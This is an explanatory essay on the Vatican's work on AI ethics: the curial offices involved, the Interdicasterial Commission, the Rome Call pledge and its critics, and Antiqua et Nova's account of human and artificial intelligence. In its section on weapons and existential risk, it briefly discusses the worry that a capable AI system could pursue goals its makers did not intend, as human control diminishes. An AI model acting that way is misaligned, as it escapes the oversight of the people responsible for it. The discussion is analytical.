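# Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Rome Call for AI Ethics and Antiqua et Nova

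## Who works on AI in the Vatican, and where Parolin's office stands

Cardinal Pietro Parolin is Secretary of State of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope. His office is one of several in the Vatican that work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The Pontifical Academy for Life, which studies the ethics of life and technology, gathers signatures for the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge first signed on 28 February 2020. Two departments of the papal government issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, on 28 January 2025. Parolin's diplomats press states to agree on common rules. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, on the human person in the time of AI. The same month he approved a commission to coordinate the Holy See's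 work on AI.

The Vatican's offices differ a good deal in what they may do and in whose name they speak, and the weight of a text depends on which office issued it. News reports tend to credit all of their work on AI to "the Vatican", which is fair as shorthand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for instance, wrote that "the Vatican enlisted tech companies" to sign the Rome Call.

### The Church's government and the pope's territory

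The Holy See and Vatican City State are separate legal entities, both headed by the pope. The Holy See governs a worldwide Church, signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors. Vatican City State is a territory of less than half a square kilometre inside Rome. Italy and the Holy See created it by treaty in 1929 so that the pope would not live under another state's power. A papal envoy at the United Nations represents the Holy See, not Vatican City State.

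The territory has its own administration, the Governorate, and its own AI guidelines, which took effect by decree on 1 January 2025. The decree runs to 13 pages, according to a Catholic News Service report in The Catholic Virginian, *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place*. It forbids AI that discriminates, harms people through subliminal manipulation, shuts out people with disabilities or endangers the state's security, along with any use that conflicts with the pope's mission. The courts may use AI to help with legal research, according to Digital Watch's summary, *The guidelines on AI 2025*. But interpreting the law, weighing the facts and passing sentence are "reserved exclusively for the magistrate", according to the guidelines as quoted in Catholic Review (2025).

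A five-member commission oversees all this. Sister Raffaella Petrini, the Governorate's president, chose its members from the legal, telecommunications and security offices. Vatican City State's notice, *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, gives them three-year terms and the job of drafting further laws, advising on proposals to test or install AI systems, and reporting every six months on AI's effects on the state. The rules apply only to the state's own offices and courts, not to Catholics elsewhere or to the companies that build AI. The Governorate's commission is separate from the Interdicasterial Commission on AI, which Leo approved for the Holy See in 2026.

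### Dicasteries and academies

The pope governs the Church through offices called the Roman Curia. Most of them are dicasteries, departments comparable to ministries. Pope Francis reorganised the Curia with *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), an apostolic constitution that is its basic law. Article 12 makes the Secretariat of State, the dicasteries and the other curial institutions legally equal. Article 30 bars them from making laws and allows them to depart from existing Church law only in individual cases, with the pope's specific approval.

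The constitution places the Academy for Life outside the Curia in the strict sense, along with the Pontifical Academies of Sciences and of Social Sciences. Each pursues research under its own statutes, and institutions of this class have their own legal personality. The academies have no governing authority, which suits the Academy for Life's work on the Rome Call because it can meet with companies and other religions without committing the Church to a doctrinal formula each time. It is still bound by the constitution's general provisions, which extend to institutions associated with the Holy See.

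The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith has the main responsibility for teaching. It promotes and protects Catholic doctrine on faith and morals and answers questions that scientific advances raise. Other curial offices must submit texts that touch on faith or morals to it before publication. It wrote *Antiqua et Nova* with the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which looks after Catholic schools and universities and the Church's contacts with artists, scientists and people who work in technology.

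The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development coordinates the Vatican's work on AI. It covers human rights, work, the economy, migration and peace, and spreads the Church's social doctrine in those fields. It therefore deals with much of the public debate about AI, including on jobs and war.

### What the Secretariat of State does

Parolin has led the Secretariat of State since October 2013, when Francis recalled him from his post as ambassador to Venezuela. He kept the office after Leo's election in May 2025 and was still signing papal decisions as Secretary of State a year later, including a *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) on the protection of minors.

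The Secretariat has three sections. The Section for General Affairs handles the pope's daily business, draws up papal documents he entrusts to it, and encourages the dicasteries to cooperate. The Section for Relations with States and International Organizations is in effect the foreign ministry. The third section looks after the diplomats, including their training and working conditions.

The foreign-relations section matters most for AI. Under article 49, it represents the Holy See in international organisations and at conferences between governments. The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 1964, with missions in New York and Geneva, so its envoys can speak in debates but cannot vote. In June 2026 one of them called for a "rigorous assessment" of AI ahead of a presentation by the UN's scientific panel on the technology, as Catholic Culture reported in *Vatican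 diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*. In July the Holy See called for "robust governance" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*.

Through the same section, the Secretariat must approve any statement on international affairs or relations with governments before a curial office can publish it. A dicastery can write about the dignity of work without this approval, but it needs approval from Parolin's office to publish a text asking governments for a treaty on AI.

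The Secretary of State convenes the regular meetings of the heads of the curial institutions, in agreement with the pope, but he is not their superior. If the Secretariat and a dicastery dispute which of them has jurisdiction over a matter, the Church's supreme tribunal decides, unless the pope rules otherwise. Parolin, who had helped to draft the 2022 reform, said at the time that it had moved administrative management from the Secretariat to the office that runs the Holy See's assets (Catholic News Agency, 2022).

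### How much authority each kind of text carries

Catholic teachings carry different degrees of authority. According to the Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964), Catholics owe a pope's teaching religious assent even when he is not defining a dogma. They are to judge how firmly he means it from the kind of document, how often he repeats the point and how he words it.

By that measure, *Magnifica Humanitas* ranks highest among the Vatican's texts on AI. It is an encyclical, one of the weightiest forms a pope ordinarily uses for his own teaching. Not every line of an encyclical is infallible, and theologians generally give its moral principles more weight than its judgements on particular policies. A papal message, such as the one Francis wrote on AI for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024, is also the pope's own teaching, but he writes it for an occasion and it carries less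 weight.

*Antiqua et Nova* is the work of the two dicasteries that signed it. Francis approved it and ordered its publication. His approval matters because, according to *Donum Veritatis*, a 1990 instruction from the doctrinal office, the office's documents share in the pope's ordinary teaching authority when he expressly approves them. But Francis approved the note in the common form, so it remains the act of the dicasteries. Only a special form of approval would have made it his own act. Such a note and a papal message both rank below an encyclical, but their order relative to each other is debatable, since the message comes from the pope himself while the note is a longer and more deliberate piece of doctrine.

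The Rome Call is a pledge that its signatories can choose whether to keep, and it falls outside this scale. Catholics are free to say that its principles are badly drafted.

A cardinal's speech adds nothing to doctrine either, but a statement's teaching authority can be a poor guide to its diplomatic importance. Parolin speaks to governments as the pope's chief diplomat, and the statements his envoys read out at the United Nations are the Holy See's official position. A foreign ministry that wants to know how the Holy See will negotiate may learn more from one of these statements than from an encyclical.

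### The Interdicasterial Commission on AI

On 3 May 2026 Pope Leo approved a commission to keep track of the many Vatican offices working on AI. He did so in an audience with Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Canadian Jesuit who was then prefect, or head, of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Czerny recorded the decision in a rescript, a written notice of something the pope has granted in an audience, dated 12 May. The Holy See published it on 16 May, nine days before the encyclical came out.

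Czerny's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) relies on article 28 of the constitution. Under that article, when a matter involves several dicasteries and calls for "mutual and frequent consultation", the head of the dicastery that took it up first may set up a special commission, once the pope has agreed. Formally, then, Czerny established the Commission with Leo's approval.

It has seven members. Four are the dicasteries for Promoting Integral Human Development, for the Doctrine of the Faith, for Culture and Education, and for Communication. The other three are the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The head of each body appoints a representative, and the pope must approve any change to the membership.

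Czerny's old dicastery coordinates the Commission for a year, a term the pope may renew. He then entrusts the task to one of the participating institutions, again for a year. *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on AI* (2026), a Vatican News report carried by Detroit Catholic, described this as each body taking its turn, but the rescript fixes no order and leaves the choice to the pope. The coordinator's job is to help the members work together and exchange information about their AI projects, including policies on the use of AI inside the Holy See. The rescript does not give the Commission the power to issue teaching or block a member's document.

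The representatives first met on 17 June 2026 at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. They presented what their institutions were already doing and recalled earlier work, including the Rome Call and Francis's peace message. According to the dicastery's account, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), they broadly agreed that the Commission would coordinate the Holy See's own offices and serve as a point of reference for AI initiatives elsewhere in the Church. Possible first steps included a map of existing projects and guidelines on the use of AI within the Holy See.

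Two weeks later, on 30 June, the Holy See Press Office (2026) announced that Sister Alessandra Smerilli, then the dicastery's secretary, would succeed Czerny as prefect on 1 September. Czerny was about to turn 80. He continued to coordinate the Commission because Smerilli entrusted that role to him as prefect emeritus, according to the dicastery's page on the Commission, *Pope Leo XIV*. Press reports often call him the Commission's president, which overstates his role, since the rescript gives the coordination to the dicastery and he exercises it on the prefect's behalf.

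Since then he has been its public face. In October he told a German newspaper that stricter rules for AI were indispensable, Kathpress reported in *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. He also found it remarkable that the heads of the big AI companies were themselves warning of the risks. In November he spoke at a European forum on AI and at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome.

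The Commission itself has produced less. "We are just getting started," Czerny said in an interview with the news agency Rome Reports, which InfoVaticana summarised in *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) on 7 December. The group meets about once a month and plans a website. Czerny still hoped to propose the guidelines, but their intended audience had grown since June. He now wanted them to serve local churches, with their administrators, priests and faithful, as well as the Curia.

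### The Secretariat's seat as an observer

Parolin's office attends as an observer and is not one of the seven members. The other observers are the Governorate and the Secretariat for the Economy, which handles the Holy See's budgets and staffing. The rescript does not provide for observers, and the dicastery's page lists the three without giving a reason.

This could reasonably be read as a demotion. Encouraging cooperation among the dicasteries is one of the Secretariat's tasks under the constitution, but the pope has put another office in charge of that cooperation on AI. Under the rescript, an observer also appoints no representative and presumably cannot take a turn as coordinator, since that role goes to a participating institution.

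The split between members and observers seems more likely to reflect the work each body does. The members are mostly bodies that study, teach or communicate, while the observers are administrative offices that will have to work under whatever AI policies the Holy See adopts. The legal route may also have played a part, because article 28 is about matters that dicasteries share, and the Secretariat is not a dicastery. But that cannot be the full explanation, since the academies are not dicasteries either and they are full members.

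The seat does not change the Secretariat's main powers. The Commission exchanges information and drafts guidelines for use inside the Church. It does not negotiate with governments, and Parolin's diplomats still speak for the Holy See at the United Nations. The two roles overlap somewhat, as Czerny's October interview suggests, because a call for stricter rules is partly addressed to governments. Under the constitution, Czerny's dicastery must keep in close contact with the Secretariat when it intends to speak publicly on such matters, and it would need the Secretariat's approval before publishing a formal document on them.

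## The Rome Call: a voluntary pledge by companies, governments and religions

The Rome Call is a short statement of principles that any organisation or individual can sign. The Pontifical Academy for Life drafted it and was among the first to sign, along with Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and an Italian minister. Other companies, universities and leaders of many religions have signed since. The RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit based at the Academy, now runs the campaign for signatures. Pope Francis set up the foundation in April 2021.

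### Why a pledge

The Rome Call's promoters argue that AI designers must themselves accept responsibility early, because they choose what data a system learns from and what goal it pursues before a court or regulator looks at it. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) extends that responsibility to the whole process, "from design through to distribution and use". It calls this approach algorethics, or ethics by design.

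Father Paolo Benanti, the foundation's scientific director, has said that algorethics requires someone to create a language that turns moral values into something a machine can compute. In a speech quoted in FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023), he explained that algorithms work on numerical values, while ethics deals with moral ones. He added that human beings remain the real experts on values.

The promoters also wanted a text that people of any religion or none could sign. Benanti told the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that they avoided the name "Vatican Call" because they wanted something non-denominational and "minimally acceptable to everyone". The document cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three times and no religious text. A pledge is also open to companies, which cannot join a treaty between states.

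### The first signatures

Five people signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Academy; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. The ceremony took place on Italian soil in front of the Vatican, and Paglia read out a speech Francis had prepared. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) also lists David Sassoli, president of the European Parliament, as a signatory, but the press release reproduced in the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) records only that he attended.

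Paglia called the signing "a starting point" for a wider movement. He also said that companies had made a commitment that would affect their costs and how they develop and distribute products.

Microsoft, one of those companies, hosted the Academy's representatives and gave them feedback while they were writing the Call, according to *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (McCormick, 2020). This probably made the principles easier for a technology company to accept, but it also gave critics a reason to ask how much the Call would require of Microsoft.

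### Ethics, education and rights

Most of the document deals with three "impact areas". Under ethics, the signatories state that AI must serve people, protect the environment and never exploit anyone, and that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. Under education, they call for new curricula that combine the humanities, science and technology. They also want lifelong learning and offline services for older people while society goes digital, and AI tools that help people with disabilities learn.

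The section on rights comes closest to calling for law. It proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision as well as its purpose. It encourages new regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition, and describes legal rules as indispensable "in some cases", which it does not list.

### The six principles in an asylum office

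The Call ends with six principles, each in a long and a short version. To see what they mean in practice, suppose an immigration ministry buys a system that reads transcripts of asylum interviews, compares them with past cases and with reports on the applicant's country, and gives the officer a credibility score for the claim.

Under **transparency**, AI systems must "in principle" be explainable or, in the shorter wording, understandable to all. The ministry should therefore be able to explain a low score. But Kahn pointed out that the text does not specify whether the explanation must go to the system's creators, its users or the people it affects. A technical printout might be enough for the ministry's engineers but useless to a refugee preparing an appeal. Some of the most effective algorithms are also very hard for anyone to interpret. Stuart Madnick, a professor at the MIT Sloan School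 of Management, told McCormick that perhaps nobody will reject transparency, but people may mean very different things by it.

**Inclusion** means taking everyone's needs into account so that everyone can benefit. The system would have to work for speakers of rare languages and for traumatised people who tell their story out of order. The definition doesn't specify how much worse the results for a small group can be before the system violates the principle.

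**Accountability**, which appears as "responsibility" in the original text, means that someone must always answer for what a machine does. The ministry could not blame its software for a wrongful refusal, but the officer, the minister and the supplier could each blame one of the others. The Call does not specify which of them must answer, and it gives the applicant no right of appeal.

**Impartiality** rules out creating biases or acting on them. If officers used to refuse people from one region too readily, a system trained on their decisions would do the same. But people from a country at war often have stronger asylum claims, so approval rates should differ by nationality. The ministry could aim for equal error rates across nationalities, or for a score that means the same thing for every nationality. When the share of valid claims differs between groups, an imperfect system generally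 cannot achieve both, and the Call includes no criterion for choosing between them.

**Reliability** has the least detailed definition, which is only that AI systems must be able to work reliably. Researchers disagree about how to measure that, as Kahn noted. In an asylum office, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors, because a wrongful refusal can send someone back to prison or torture. The ministry may also never learn which refusals were wrong.

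**Security and privacy** requires systems to work securely and respect the privacy of "users". The word is awkward here because the user is the officer, while the person at risk is the applicant, whose testimony could endanger relatives if their home government obtained it. The principle does not cover how long the ministry may keep the interview or whether it may share it with the police.

None of the six principles settles whether the ministry should use such a system at all. Francis (2023) went further when he spoke about asylum seekers in January 2023, saying it is unacceptable that "the decision about someone's life and future be entrusted to an algorithm". Pope Leo XIV (2026) made a similar point in October 2026 in a speech to guests of the Academy, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. He warned that a person entered in a border-control database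 can end up as a mere piece of data, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control.

Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, complained instead that the principles demand too much. He called them "an impossible dream" in TechTarget's *The pope, with Microsoft and IBM, calls for AI ethics*, because technology has limits and cultures define terms such as privacy and bias differently. He is right if the principles are read literally, since probably no system is free of every bias. It makes more sense to read them as aims, but then a company can fall well short of them and still say it is trying.

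### Jewish, Muslim and Asian religious leaders sign

The Call gained its first signatures from other religions on 10 January 2023, at the Casina Pio IV in the Vatican. The RenAIssance Foundation hosted the ceremony with the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an Islamic organisation in the United Arab Emirates. Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Chief Rabbinate's council, signed alongside Paglia. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah signed for the Forum's president, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who sent a video message. Microsoft, IBM and FAO sent senior representatives, who reaffirmed their commitment.

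Francis received the group the same day. He described the Rome Call as "a useful tool for a common dialogue" and hoped that algorethics would shape technical solutions as well as public debate. He was glad that the group wanted to involve the other world religions. Paglia then announced that leaders of Eastern traditions would sign the Call in Japan that July.

The event took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024, a year later than planned. The foundation chose the city as a symbol of the destruction that technology can cause. The Academy organised it with Religions for Peace Japan and its two partners from 2023. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders were among those who signed in the Peace Memorial Park, and Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace*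 (2024) also lists Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism.

Francis did not attend, but in a message quoted by Omnes, a Catholic magazine, he asked the signatories to show the world they were united in wanting to protect human dignity "in this new machine age". He also told them the cultural riches of peoples and religions were key to managing technology wisely.

The organisers noted in their press release that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition, and concluded that the Call represents "most people on the planet". That is an overstatement, because several of these religions have no leader who can sign for all their followers, and nobody consulted the followers.

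The event also produced Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, which applies the six principles to generative AI, the kind that makes text, images, sound and video. Two of the principles change considerably. Transparency now means that people can immediately recognise machine-made content, and accountability means that they can trace where a picture or a recording came from, which requires standards to certify its source. The other four stay closer to the original. They call for respecting different cultures and languages, not amplifying existing biases, making systems robust, and protecting users' security and privacy.

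The new versions of transparency and accountability are easier to check than the old ones because an outsider can test whether a video carries a label. But the Addendum specifies no technical standard or deadline. In a separate Hiroshima Appeal, the organisers urged an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

### Who else has signed, and who has not

Eight universities signed the Call at a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana in October 2022, and deans from Latin American universities joined at a meeting with Francis in September 2023. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, endorsed the Call in spring 2024, according to Vatican News (2024).

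Among large technology companies, Cisco signed on 24 April 2024 (Vatican, *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2024), and Qualcomm followed in June 2025 (De Persis, *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). The business software company Salesforce signed that October (Pontifical Academy for Life, *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025) and was still the latest company signing on the foundation's news page in early December 2026. Newer supporters include a girls' school in Dallas and, since January 2026, two civil-society groups, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya and the Roya Institute for Global Justice. There is no reliable current count of supporters because the foundation lists them by category without an overall total.

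Kahn noticed in 2020 that Google, Amazon and Facebook were missing from the signatories. The foundation's news page shows no signing by any of them since, nor by OpenAI or Anthropic. It is not public whether the Academy asked these companies and they declined. Their absence weakens the promoters' case, which rests on getting the people who build AI to accept responsibility for it, although two signatories, Microsoft and IBM, do develop AI models.

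### Does signing change what companies do?

According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page, organisations that join must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote the Call, and report on what they have done. They must not have adopted policies that conflict with it. In return they get a place in a network and "visibility" on the foundation's website. The page mentions no audit, no penalty for breaking the pledge and no procedure for removing a signatory.

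Critics quickly objected that the pledge was not binding. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) warned of "ethics washing", in which companies use vague promises to deflect criticism and ward off regulation. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) that technology companies need binding, detailed policies. Her institute wanted them to open their technology to outside researchers and protect whistleblowers. An earlier paper, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), had warned that such declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

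Catholic writers have made the same criticism. An article in America, a Jesuit magazine, described the Call's language as positive and generic, with "little in the way of enforcement or accountability", and used Microsoft as its example. Kahn had already suggested that some of Microsoft's work for the US military, such as drone targeting, might not fit the Vatican's principles. The company had just won a large Pentagon cloud contract. The Call contains no rule on military contracts, so it is hard to show that such a contract would breach it.

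Mind Matters' *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?* (2020) objected to the Rome Call out of concern for the Church. It argued that bishops dilute their witness on matters such as abortion and human rights when they pronounce on subjects where they have no special insight.

Benanti replies that critics expect the wrong thing from the Call. He told Cisco's newsroom that it is a voluntary "offer of value" and "not about evaluation or compliance". He compared it to Central Park, where New York kept land from developers and the whole area benefited. The promoters can also point out that the Call asks for regulation, so it is unfair to treat it as a substitute for law. An Academy spokesperson described the Call to Axios as a "first step toward awareness and engagement".

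This is a reasonable defence of a modest document, but its promoters have sometimes made stronger claims for it. In the original text, the sponsors express a "desire to work together" to promote ethical AI. On the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call* page, the signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, and the press release for the 2023 signing went further, saying that the Call "binds" them. If companies get credit for a binding commitment, it is fair to ask who checks that they keep it.

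There appears to be no public evidence that any signatory changed a product, contract or policy because it had signed. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), which covers October 2022 to October 2023, lists conferences, signings, Benanti's appointment to a UN advisory body on AI and a study of AI in migration, but reports no change in any signatory's conduct. FAO (2021) published statements from the first signatories a year after the signing. In its statement, IBM described its governance framework, risk assessments and training, but did not attribute any of them to the Call.

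Good conduct by signatories would be little evidence that the Call changed their behaviour, because the foundation looks for organisations that have already shown a commitment to AI ethics. The Next Web noted that the six principles were common in corporate programmes, including Microsoft's, before the Call existed. A fairer test would compare what a company did before and after it signed. The foundation could make that possible by publishing dated commitments and the reports it already requires.

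The Call has done better at bringing religious leaders together with Microsoft and IBM, and it has kept them talking for more than six years. Those conversations may have influenced some executives in ways that would not appear in any report, but that is much less than the responsibility the promoters set out to secure.

Leo's speech to the Academy's guests in October 2026 came close to what the critics of 2020 had asked for. He said that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the most urgent need is for institutions that can put them into practice. He called for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", as translated in the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He was speaking mainly of international institutions, which the Academy has no power to create. The Academy's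 next step, on 16 November, was to agree with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace to work more closely on AI ethics through interreligious dialogue.

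## Antiqua et Nova: what the Church teaches about AI and human intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* explains in 117 numbered paragraphs how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence and what that means for its use. The Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education wrote it. Their prefects, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it along with a secretary from each department, Monsignor Armando Matteo and Bishop Paul Tighe. Francis approved the text on 14 January 2025. It is dated 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account of the mind it relies on.

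According to paragraph 5 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, the dicasteries wrote mainly for people who hand on the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also for anyone who thinks technology should serve people and the common good. The note aims to explain to believers and non-believers what AI is and how it can contribute to human progress, according to the commentary *AI and the Vatican*. The doctrinal office has often used such notes for a different purpose, to correct errors or reaffirm disputed teachings.

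### Two meanings of intelligence

The argument starts from how AI researchers use the word "intelligence". John McCarthy, the computer scientist who organised the 1956 workshop that launched the field, wanted machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. A machine passes the Turing test if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Both McCarthy's goal and the test define intelligence by its function, so it doesn't matter how a machine arrives at the right answers.

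In paragraphs 10 to 12, Antiqua et Nova accepts this as a description of AI but not of people. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, and that a test of particular intellectual tasks leaves out emotions, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility. It concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". A footnote allows people to speak of machines thinking, provided they mean calculation.

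Antiqua et Nova gives an account of human intelligence in paragraphs 13 to 29. The dicasteries take from Aquinas a distinction between reason, which works through an argument step by step, and intellect, which grasps a truth directly. Someone checking a long proof uses reason to follow its steps, but every argument has to start from some truths grasped by intellect, such as that a whole is greater than its part. Aquinas regarded reason and intellect as two modes of a single power. The dicasteries add that being rational includes willing, loving, choosing and desiring.

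Antiqua et Nova also says that human intelligence needs a body. Catholic teaching holds that body and soul form a single nature, so the body is more than a container for the mind. The document adds that people learn with and through one another, and that they want to know the truth even when it has no practical use. The dicasteries believe this desire ultimately leads to God. Paragraph 27's examples of human intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss and a friend who knows the right thing to say.

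Antiqua et Nova holds that AI does not meet this standard. AI processes data by computational logic and has no body or personal history. It cannot learn what a person learns from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. Paragraph 35 concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

Antiqua et Nova also gives a moral reason for insisting on the difference between human and artificial intelligence. If intelligence is just the ability to perform tasks, people may start to value one another by that ability, and so value an unborn child, an unconscious patient or a suffering old person less. This is probably the part of the argument with the widest appeal, and it doesn't depend on the rest, because the dicasteries hold that a person's worth has nothing to do with skills or achievements. Someone could therefore believe that machines think exactly as people do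 and still hold that an unconscious patient has full human dignity.

### Who answers for what a machine does

The dicasteries argue that only a human being can be a moral agent, because only a human being acts freely, accepts the consequences and listens to a conscience (paragraph 39). A machine can choose among options using criteria or statistics, but the dicasteries do not count that as a moral decision. Ultimate responsibility must therefore rest with the people who make decisions using AI, with accountability at each stage (paragraph 44). Because users chose to delegate some of their power to the machine, they share that responsibility with developers (paragraph 46).

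When a hospital uses AI to recommend treatments, Antiqua et Nova requires that a human being always make the decision (paragraph 74). A doctor who follows a bad recommendation therefore cannot blame the software, and neither can the developer who trained it on poor data or the managers who bought it without testing it.

*Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges that this gets harder with very deep neural networks, because it may be impossible to reconstruct how the system reached its result. Paragraph 45 adds that people may lose some control over AI as it gets better at learning independently. The document does not explain how anyone can fairly answer for such a system. The doctor in the example can take responsibility for a recommendation only if she had a real chance to check it.

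### Corporate power and artificial companions

*Antiqua et Nova* objects in paragraph 53 to the concentration of power over AI "in the hands of a few powerful companies". It argues that no single person can oversee the vast datasets these systems use, so a company could manipulate AI for profit or to steer public opinion. Paragraph 64 adds that the big AI companies might keep most of the value AI creates, at the expense of the businesses that use it.

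Alexander Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, complains in his commentary *Antiqua et nova* (2025) that the dicasteries do not say what anyone should do about this. He wants to know how to democratise AI and make it a public good. He also says they do not discuss global regulation, even in the passage on war.

That criticism is a little too harsh, because Antiqua et Nova calls for regulation in several places, and a footnote quotes Francis welcoming international organisations' efforts to regulate AI. The document also invokes subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do well. Paragraph 110 asks everyone from individual users and families to governments and international organisations to act at their proper level. But the document proposes no treaty, competition law or new institution, so Filipović's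 complaint about corporate power is largely justified.

Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 61 that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy, because emotions involve the whole person, including the body. It also says that people should never present AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud someone is a grave wrong. Paragraph 63 allows for AI that helps people form real relationships. This could include a chatbot that helps a shy teenager prepare to talk to classmates, but not one that takes the classmates' place.

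Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, wrote in Commonweal in 2025 that the claim about empathy "seems true now" but is far from certain to remain so. He was more worried about AI that only appears to care, because people may come to trust it as a friend whether or not it feels anything.

Mark Graves, a computer scientist and theologian, takes the opposite side in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence*. He asks who is entitled to call someone's meaningful relationship with a machine inauthentic if that person entered it knowingly. The dicasteries could reply that even if the user knows it is a machine, there is still no other person in the relationship. That is a good argument against calling the machine a friend, but it doesn't show that the user gains nothing from the relationship.

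### Weapons and existential risk

Paragraphs 99 and 100 contain two objections to lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. The first is that these weapons make war easier to wage, when it should be a last resort in self-defence, and could set off a destabilising arms race. The second is that they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. The dicasteries repeat Francis's appeal to the G7 leaders in June 2024 to ban the use of these weapons. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told them.

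Paragraph 103 sets a looser standard for military AI in general. It does not ban the technology but requires "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for its development and use. An army could presumably use AI to plan its supply routes, but not to let a drone pick its own human targets. A harder case, between these two, is a system that proposes targets while an officer has ten seconds to approve each one. Antiqua et Nova calls for "proper human control" but does not define it, so it is unclear whether the officer's approval would be enough.

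After discussing weapons, *Antiqua et Nova* turns to existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It says machines that kill with precision are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. Paragraph 101 says this danger "demands serious attention", but the next paragraph describes misuse by people with malicious intentions as the more immediate and pressing concern.

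This ranking follows from the dicasteries' view of AI as a tool, since a tool is dangerous mainly because of who uses it. It leaves out what many researchers who worry about existential risk have in mind, which is a capable system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. That could happen without any weapon or malicious user. Antiqua et Nova comes close to this concern in paragraph 45, which accepts that human control over AI may diminish, but it does not return to the point when it discusses existential risk.

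### Could a more capable AI prove the dicasteries wrong?

AI has advanced a great deal since January 2025. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

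The proof does not refute *Antiqua et Nova*, because the document's argument is about what kind of being produced the proof. Paragraphs 8 and 9 already accept that AI can outdo people in some fields and suggest solutions its programmers did not foresee. Footnote 10 says that even if a future general AI appeared truly intelligent, "it would still remain functional in nature".

But this defence has a weakness: no achievement by a machine could count against the claim. The claim becomes a philosophical position on what a mind is, and it will persuade few people who reject the Catholic account of the soul.

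Some of the other arguments in the Vatican note depend on what machines can do. Antiqua et Nova describes AI as "lacking a physical body" in paragraph 31 and says in paragraph 32 that it "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". Engineers could give AI a body by putting it into robots, and the word "currently" implies that AI may one day replicate moral discernment too. If it did, the dicasteries would have to rely on footnote 10 instead.

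Graves challenges these points, arguing that AI already has a kind of embodiment in its hardware and software, and more of one in robots and self-driving cars. He would treat AI as an emerging form of agency that needs moral guidance, which churches could help provide. He agrees that human and artificial intelligence differ, and he doesn't want people to shift their responsibility onto machines. But he complains that the dicasteries are clear about what AI should not do and say too little about what it could become.

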